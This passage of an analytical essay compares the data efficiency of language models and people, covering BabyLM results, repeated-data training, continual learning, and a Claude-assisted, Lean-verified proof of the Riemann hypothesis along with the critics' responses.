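People also start with an evolved brain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at 2 bits each comes to 750 MB, or 1/80,000 the size of the training text. The genome therefore can't hold a comparable store of experience, but it could encode a good way of learning, which may take little space to describe. That would explain why people learn from so little data, but it would not show that models learn equally well.

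The most serious problem with the ratio is that a model learns far more than a teenager does. Nobody learns law, medicine and dozens of languages from 100 million words. Meta chose to use 15 trillion tokens, and a model might need far fewer to match what a teenager knows. A fairer test is to give a model 100 million words and see what it learns.

### Models trained on a child's share of text

In the main track of the 2025 BabyLM contest, entrants could use up to 100 million words and go through them about ten times. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some models did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. All of them fell short of people on GLUE, which tests language understanding, for example by asking whether one sentence follows from another. Progress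 in this track had also stalled. The best new entry scored 58.4 on the language tasks, while the previous year's winning method scored up to 63.0.

The small models could not reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the internal parts needed for this developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times what a young teenager has heard and read. Models may therefore need little or no more data than people to become able to choose grammatical sentences, but they seem to need much more to become able to learn from a prompt, at least with current training methods.

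The 2026 contest also has a track limited to 10 million words. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten of the track's models as they stood in September. The models chose the grammatical sentence 67% to 73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On everyday physical knowledge they scored 36% to 41%, where guessing gives 37.5%. They also did badly at keeping track of objects, such as a key that someone moves from a drawer to a box.

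These failures do not show that people would do better with the same input. A child who hears 21,000 words a day takes about 16 months to hear 10 million, and children learn where keys are mainly by looking. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on recordings of children's surroundings and cautions that such models are not models of how children think.

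Some entries also rely on more data than the word limit suggests. *Qwenfant* (2026) describes a model that ranked first in the contest's multilingual track when its makers submitted it. They had used an existing large language model to summarise and translate the training text, so the selection of what to keep depended on a model trained on vastly more words than the new one.

### Getting more out of the same text

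Developers had little reason to use text sparingly while new text was plentiful. Now that it is running short, researchers are studying how much a model gains from training on the same text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, but that the benefit of further repetition fades quickly.

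Better training methods raise that limit. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, gave their models only 200 million tokens but as much computing power as they could use. With ordinary settings, too many passes or too many parameters made predictions on new text worse. They then raised weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training, to as much as 30 times the usual level. After that, larger models always did better, and the loss on new text followed this curve:

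loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

A model with 300 million parameters has a loss of about 3.60, and even an infinitely large one would not get below 3.43. A bigger model can therefore replace only some of the missing data. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained 300-million-parameter models worked better, with an estimated limit of 3.27. One explanation is that each model learns different patterns from the same text.

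Kim and colleagues estimate that combining these methods could match what the ordinary approach would achieve with 5.17 times as much text. The saving was greater when they trained an existing model further on mathematical text, where their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual one did with 73 billion.

Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, made even more passes over the same text useful by adjusting the parameters after smaller batches and joining the documents in a new order on every pass. With 1 billion tokens of text, a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept improving until the 32nd pass instead of the 8th, and one with 153 million parameters until the 240th instead of the 40th. But small batches make training slow, because each adjustment depends on the one before. Min estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens could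 take over 20 years.

A fivefold saving would reduce the factor of 150,000 to about 29,000, so these methods close little of the gap. They also repeat text in a way that people do not. Choshen and colleagues consider hundreds of passes over the same text an implausible model of how children learn, though they allow that remembering something may be a little like hearing it again.

### Driving and housework

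Replying to Musk, LeCun similarly compared a 17-year-old's 20 hours of driving practice with the billions of hours of data that companies have collected without producing a level-5 car. Level 5 means driving without human intervention in all conditions (El Cronista, 2026).

One reply that NDTV reprinted was that the 17-year-old had really had 17 years of training. This is a good objection to the 20-hour figure, because a teenager already knows what a pedestrian is, how objects move and what other people are likely to do. But 17 years contain about 93,000 waking hours, and a billion hours is more than 10,000 times as many. The comparison is rough, since most of a teenager's waking hours have nothing to do with driving and companies may train on only part of what their cars record.

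Another reply was that driverless cars already carry passengers and drive better than people. Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in parts of several American cities. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and co-authors at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips with human driving in the same areas. They found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The study comes from the company itself, and its data cover only places where Waymo had chosen to operate, up to January 2025.

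A new driver would also fail LeCun's standard. A teenager with 20 hours of practice can't drive safely in all conditions, and according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, American teenagers have almost three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Driverless taxis show that machines can learn to drive well, but they don't refute LeCun's point about efficiency. The companies that built them needed an enormous amount of driving data, while a person who can drive in Phoenix can usually drive in Oslo after a short adjustment.

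LeCun's argument also compares one person with the whole AI industry. The model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and the software in a driverless taxi are different systems with different training. The comparison is a fair answer to the claim that AI in general has surpassed people, but it is weak evidence about how efficiently a language model learns.

LeCun added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented a model that let robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not been trained in, though they still made many mistakes. That October, 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot and planned for human operators to guide it remotely through chores it had not learned. Robots may have improved considerably since then.

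Household robots also lack data, unlike language models, because nobody has a record of housework comparable to the written web. Physical Intelligence used only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes, together with data from other robots and the web. An eight-year-old has had about 40,000 waking hours of practice with a body. Clumsy robots are therefore weaker evidence of inefficient learning than LeCun suggests.

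### What Sutskever and Ng offer as evidence

Sutskever bases his claim that models generalise much worse than people on everyday observations, and gave no measurements. He told Patel that a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the amount of data used to pretrain a model and knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply" and does not make the mistakes AI systems make. CTech, an Israeli business news site, quotes him as calling the difference "super obvious". He said he was not sure why a model can reintroduce a bug it has just fixed.

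One possible explanation Sutskever discussed is that people can tell how they are doing before they finish. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, whereas a model in simple reinforcement learning gets no feedback until the final score. A value function is software that makes such judgements along the way. Sutskever suggested that emotions play this role in people. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear. Yet Sutskever thinks a model can learn anything without a value function that it could learn with one, only more slowly. A value function might therefore make practice more efficient without explaining why people apply what they learn more widely than models do.

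He also suggested that evolution may give us a lot of help with seeing and moving from birth, since our ancestors did both for millions of years. Later in the interview, he argued that this can't be the whole explanation, because people also learn mathematics and programming well, and both are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. This is his best argument that people have a better general method of learning, but it isn't conclusive, since mathematics and programming may draw on older abilities such as planning and spatial thinking.

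Newer evidence counts against the broadest version of Sutskever's claim. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games within its context window and usually needed fewer actions than people, though it may have practised on similar games. The claim is easier to defend for training, where models still need many examples to change their parameters usefully.

Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, based a similar claim on how companies build models. In his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* (The Batch, December 2025), he wrote that to make a model do well in a specialised area of medicine or finance, a company's researchers may have to find or generate a lot of data, remove poor material and duplicates, and paraphrase the rest. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of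 tasks. People see far less text and practise far less, but can handle a wider range of tasks.

Ng's account is useful because it describes what companies spend their time on, but he gives no figures. As with Mechanize's week-long tasks, companies may choose this work because it brings quick results, so their choice doesn't necessarily mean that skills transfer badly.

The same issue of The Batch describes a method that needs much less data. Researchers led by Osman Batur İnce trained a system to connect a language model to new kinds of input, such as satellite images or diagrams of molecules. After practising on large collections of pictures, sounds and videos, the system could adapt to a new kind of input from 32 examples. On astronomical images, its captions scored over 215 on a measure of similarity to human captions, compared with 105 for the next-best method. Broad practice made later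 learning much more efficient, as Amodei would predict. But that practice used tens or hundreds of thousands of examples from each collection, so Ng's point about the work behind such results also holds.

### Learning on the job

Ng suggests that people may generalise better partly because they learn continuously from feedback. A new employee who sends a report to the wrong client is unlikely to do it again, and after six months knows which clients complain, which figures are unreliable and whom to ask. A model with fixed parameters starts its hundredth report with the same abilities it had for its first, unless someone gives it a record of what happened before.

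The simplest remedy is a longer context window. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, could take in 400,000 tokens, or about 300,000 words. A person would need about 20 hours, roughly half a working week, to read that much. Windows can grow, but the model still has to find the relevant sentence in all that text.

Saved notes take up less room. They also have an advantage over training, because the reversal curse affects facts learned in training but not those in the prompt. But much of what an employee learns is hard to write down. An editor can easily write a note like "Never use semicolons", but not one that captures their sense of which paragraph will bore readers. Ng mentions writing in particular styles as a task models still did poorly after training on the whole public web.

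Developers can also retrain a model periodically. This changes its parameters and can teach it skills as well as facts, but the developer decides when it happens. GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff was 31 August 2025, more than three months before its release. A company's confidential reports may never enter the training data, in which case retraining would update the model's general knowledge but add nothing about that company's clients.

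The closest equivalent to an employee's learning would be to update the parameters while the model is in use. The main difficulty is that new training can overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A tiny model shows why. It has two parameters and computes

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the model has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. It now has to learn to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Because the second input is 0, training changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The model now gets the new case right, but it answers 4 instead of 2 in the old one.

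The model can fit both cases, since w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would give 2 and 3. Training finds this solution when it includes both cases, but not when it includes only the new one, because then nothing penalises the mistake on the old case. Developers therefore often mix old material into new training, but this makes every update more expensive, and a company that uses someone else's model usually doesn't have the data that model was trained on.

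Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989 with a network that learned to add one to a number and then lost this skill as it learned to add two. Language models have the same problem. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and co-authors taught a model new facts by adjusting all its parameters, and its score on older trivia questions fell by 89%. When they adjusted only a few entries in a memory built into the model, it learned as many new facts and the score fell by 11%.

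In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and co-authors found that reinforcement learning damaged a model's old skills less than imitating worked examples, even when both taught the new task equally well. They attribute this to the model learning from its own attempts, which keeps its behavior closer to what it was before. This may be why companies can use reinforcement learning to add many skills without ruining the model, but it doesn't help with feedback that no program can score.

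In 2026, Yang and colleagues tried to protect a small model's old abilities directly. While they trained it on new relationships in text, they also trained it to keep its earlier predictions on ordinary passages. This worked better than continued training alone in both of their runs, but the gain was small. The best model scored 42.25 overall, compared with 42.02 for the team's earlier model. The experiment is also weak evidence for how well the method would work on a commercial model that has to learn from months of office work.

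They also found that, in some controlled tasks, further training restored a model's accuracy on familiar examples, but the model could no longer reliably apply the same method to new ones. A company that updated a model every night and tested it each morning with the same questions might therefore see perfect scores even after the model had lost the underlying skill.

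## Unsolved problems as a test of whether models go beyond their data

A perfect score on familiar questions is poor evidence that a model has a method for answering them. Unsolved problems are a better test of this, because a model can't recall an answer that nobody has found.

A model that solves an unsolved problem may still recall the parts of the solution from its training data. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected two groups of medical papers. One showed that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other showed that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually viscous blood. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later trial gave the idea some support. Swanson had drawn a new conclusion from facts already in print. Patel asked why models that have read almost everything don't make discoveries like this.

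A discovery by a model shows that it did not retrieve the complete answer from its training data, but it may still have recombined known parts. Even the first conclusion holds only if the result is new and correct and the model supplied an important part of it.

### Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found papers that already solved them. Weil deleted his post after Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution.

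The search was useful, but GPT-5 only retrieved proofs from existing papers. If it had written out one of those proofs without naming the paper, people might have mistaken the proof for a new discovery.

Real solutions soon followed. In its news for January 2026, Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists proofs that people and AI produced together for previously open Erdős problems. In August OpenAI released ten results on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI put the total computing cost at about $2,000, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

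Announcements that a model has solved an open problem usually leave out the failures. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set includes them, because it gives each model the same 68 problems and a fixed budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two. It did far better on the ordinary FrontierMath problems, whose authors know the answers. The comparison is a little unfair, since everyone who has tried the unsolved problems has failed. GPT-6 Astra might also have solved more of them with a larger budget.

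### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so the number of manuscripts is not a count of solved problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that several AI results without Lean proofs have had to be retracted, but none with Lean proofs have. However, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*, experts also found flaws in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs, such as unusual assumptions or a formal statement that did not match the intended theorem.

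The best-known manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how regularly prime numbers occur. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. Adding up 1/ln x for every whole number x from 2 to a trillion predicts about 37.6 billion primes, only about 38,000 too many. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, implies that this error never exceeds the square root of the range, here a million, apart from slowly growing factors.

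Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals 0) determine the errors in the prime count. If no zero has a real part above σ, the error for primes up to n grows roughly like n^σ at most. His hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros have real part ½. OpenAI claimed in its manuscript that none has a real part above 7/8, which mathematicians call the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes with up to 100 digits. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, 7/8 limits the error to about 10⁸⁷·⁵, less than one ten-billionth of the total. The full hypothesis reduces it to about 10⁵⁰.

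Others have built on this result. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reuses one of its propositions to get a stronger bound. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) gives another proof, though with the much weaker bound of 599/600.

### From a failed attempt to a proof

In August 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it found a proof that more than two-thirds of the zeros lie on the line where the real part is ½ and do not coincide with other zeros. Mathematicians had previously proved only that about five-twelfths of the zeros lie on the line. Anthropic describes the result as a by-product that extended mathematicians' existing ideas.

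Claude did part of this work without a person directing it. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) contains the transcript of a Claude agent that worked on a related bound for three and a half hours. Another copy of Claude had told it to develop an idea. The agent found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. Even so, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

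Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began the successful attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis on 6 October, using an internal version of Claude. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the timeline in Alpöge's four-page note starts that day with a mathematical idea from OpenAI's release. The decisive step came on 15 November, and a day later the proof also covered a generalised version of the hypothesis, according to *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (HeadTopics, 2026). Alpöge published the proof on 20 November.

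The proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a simpler setting, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every solution and arranged for each zero to be repeated m times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, so

number of solutions ≤ D / m

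If the polynomial has degree 1,000 and each zero is repeated 50 times, the equation has at most 20 solutions. Mathematicians can detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation, which had made it hard to extend the argument to ordinary primes.

Alpöge and Claude replaced repetition with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. By Alpöge's account, he had them combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then proposed that the chain for primes up to X should contain √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish mathematicians and wrote that there were tens of comparable moments. He added, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish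 line". According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he also acknowledged a limited command of some of the mathematics.

Alpöge's account is the only detailed evidence of who did what. He works for Anthropic, which had listed its shares the day before, though he denied any link with the timing. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that the published material doesn't let outsiders repeat the work with the public version of Claude. But Alpöge gave much of the credit to the model, even though he had an obvious reason to claim more for himself.

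There is no sign that anyone had already solved the problem, as had happened with the Erdős papers. Alessandro Maria Masullo released his own 940-page attempt on the day of Alpöge's announcement, after 12 years of work, but said it was far from ready.

### What the certificate covers

On 21 November the groups that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis were correct. Lean's kernel, a small program that applies basic logical rules, checks every step, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, and the check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

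A proof can pass this check without proving what people think it does. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) notes that the proof's author may have added an assumption, proved a weaker theorem or imposed a condition that nothing can meet. For example, "every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is logically true because there are no such primes. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), one member recalled that others quickly found ways to cheat a proposed blockchain system for verified proofs.

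Alpöge and Claude could not have weakened the statement unnoticed, because other people had already written it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding the hypothesis to Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the new proof ends in exactly that statement and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. He compiled all 175,187 files and ran independent checking programs, one of which accepted the proof in a little over three minutes. According to Mint (2026), two of the checkers that the Lean groups used have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. An error in Lean itself is therefore unlikely to explain why the proof was accepted.

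According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the verified theorems also cover the generalised hypothesis, though only for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, and not for all L-functions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. It later changed the label to "active", according to Kenh14's *Tuyên bố dùng AI giải xong bài toán 167 năm tuổi*. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay is little evidence of whether the proof is right.

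The certificate doesn't show that anyone understands the proof. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto considered it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Some mathematicians objected to the release for this reason. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof without fully understanding it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*.

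### From 17 million lines to six pages

Alpöge wrote that a version of the proof in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many news reports repeated the figure. On 23 November he admitted that the figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. Alpöge said that he had not tried to keep the proof short and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

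He was right about that. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version that proves the same five main theorems in 76,000 lines instead of 17.4 million, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The new version has about 113,000 lines including comments and blank lines, and Claude wrote both the code and the explanations, according to HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis*.

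Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the central argument in 15 steps. The proof constructs objects that are divisible by very large numbers but can't be large. A nonzero whole number divisible by 1,000 is at least 1,000 in size, so requirements on divisibility and size can conflict. In the proof, this conflict leads to the exponent ½. Rubinstein also traced unexpected links between primes, elliptic curves and theta functions.

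On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a six-page note she wrote with help from ChatGPT. Holtz takes a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at the fourth powers j⁴ (1, 16, 81 and so on). She weights each sample by 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power. Her main result is a proof that if the weighted average of these samples stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis is true, because any zero off the critical line would eventually push the average above the limit (MeteoWeb, 2026).

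Her note does not prove the hardest part, that the average stays below the limit. For that she relies on the Lean proof. Two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, are meant to explain the whole argument, but AI wrote much of the text and nobody has fully reviewed it. By the end of November critics had raised minor points about terminology and technical details, but no one had shown a serious error in the proof.

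### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after its release, but argued that people were drawing the wrong conclusions from it. His first objection, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), is that Claude needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician and, as far as he could tell, could not have found the proof alone. He adds that an artificial general intelligence would not have needed that help.

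Alpöge's guidance clearly mattered. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz described the pair as "A very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse." But guidance doesn't explain the ideas that surprised Alpöge, especially in a field he had not mastered. The August transcript also shows a Claude agent changing direction without human help, though on a much smaller problem. Nobody has reported running the same model on the same problem for six weeks without Alpöge, so we don't know whether it could have succeeded alone. Needing a partner is also weaker evidence against general intelligence than Marcus suggests, since mathematicians often need collaborators too.

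Marcus also argues that the work depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people took years to write. The length of the shortened proof supports his argument, because its 76,000 lines are less than 4% of the length of the library they build on. But Lean mainly checks proofs. It can fill in small steps automatically, but the idea of using a chain of √X theta lifts did not come from Lean.

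Models can now also write formal mathematics on a large scale. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project, funded for several years, to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude completed the formalisation in eleven days, with about 14 million lines of Lean. If so, the lack of a human-written library is becoming less of an obstacle. However, this applies only to mathematics, where a model can check each new entry, which it can't do in a field such as business strategy.

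Marcus wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof had not introduced any techniques or general lessons. He also called it inelegant because he took the joke about its 250,000 pages as fact. His objection about techniques looks much weaker now. Rubinstein's explanation and Holtz's note describe an argument that other mathematicians can study, and on 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. The extension assumes three outside theorems, and experts still need to confirm that it states them correctly.

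Claude's August result on the zeros had a similar history. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a September paper with a new proof of the result and an October paper that slightly improves it. These papers suggest that AI proofs can lead to further work. Mathematicians can also use a proven theorem before they understand its proof, and *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026) cited the Riemann proof and Sutherland's checks within days.

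Marcus's best objection is that success in mathematics may not carry over to fields such as biology, business or robotics, where no program can verify the answer. He compares the proof with Deep Blue's brute-force chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. Later work on the proof is all mathematics, so it can't settle whether the success carries over to those fields.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Mowshowitz quotes him as arguing that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Yudkowsky also makes the good point that companies could have publicised whichever famous problems happened to be easy for AI, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a solution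 around 2035. Claude itself had put the chance of one within 40 days at 0.05%.

Yudkowsky and Marcus agree more than their tone suggests, since both think progress depends on being able to test answers. They disagree about how much can be tested. Yudkowsky's example, making AI better at making AI, is testable in part, but the results so far are modest. In METR's training-speed contest, which is scored by time, agents gained very little. They ran on older models than the one Alpöge used, but their results still show that an exact test doesn't guarantee fast progress.

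### Recombination, search and learning

The Riemann proof largely recombines known ideas. Stepanov's argument, theta lifts and elliptic curves all existed before any language model. But it isn't retrieval in the ordinary sense, because Claude had no text showing that these ideas belonged together or how long the chain of argument should be. Human proofs also combine earlier results. If Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" includes finding a new combination that solves a problem open since 1859, it is compatible with much of what people call mathematical creativity.

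Search explains part of the success, though not through brute force. If a proof has 15 essential steps and a model can think of 20 plausible ideas for each, trying every complete combination would take 20¹⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, attempts. If the model can check each step separately before moving on, it needs at most 15 × 20 = 300 checks.

Real proofs are harder than this example. Lean can confirm that a step is correct, but not that it brings the proof any closer. Infinitely many true statements about primes would be useless in a given proof. Someone has to judge which steps are promising, and Alpöge says he and Claude shared that work. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may have taught Claude some of this judgement, but Anthropic has not shown where it came from.

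Discovery is much weaker evidence about how efficiently a model learns. Claude may have trained on more number theory than any person could read, and a very inefficient learner could still make discoveries after enough training. A model can also make a discovery without its parameters changing while it works, because its notes and Lean files can hold what it has already established. So the proof is good evidence against the claim that models can only repeat their data, but it does little to weaken Sutskever's claim that people learn from far less data.

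### Research that no program can check

Establishing who discovered something is harder outside mathematics. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A Copenhagen research group then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*. If those findings reached the model used in the claimed discovery, through its training or prompts, that model did not start from an open question.

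The dispute resembles the Erdős episode, but a literature search might not have settled this one. Scientists now give models unpublished results, so a model may have been given an idea that appears in no journal. The group's statement doesn't show that Claude contributed nothing. To find out what Claude contributed, someone would need to compare its output with what the group had told it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) avoided this problem by using research questions from AI papers that had not yet appeared. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two such projects, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results as research. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

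Two projects are a small sample, and researchers may judge an alternative to their own work harshly. The models were also weaker than those available by November. But what the agents could and could not do matches METR's finding that models wrote useless designs for new evaluations. An agent can run its code to see whether it works, but it has no comparable way to check whether an experiment answers the question or whether the question was worth asking.

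Alpöge and Claude worked on a question that Riemann had posed and that mathematicians had agreed for more than a century was important. Loeffler and Stoll had already put it in a form that a computer could check. Most work has none of these advantages. A manager deciding which product to drop has to define the problem, and may never learn whether another choice would have been better. Solving a problem that no mathematician had solved in 167 years therefore doesn't show that a model would make that decision better than an ordinary manager.
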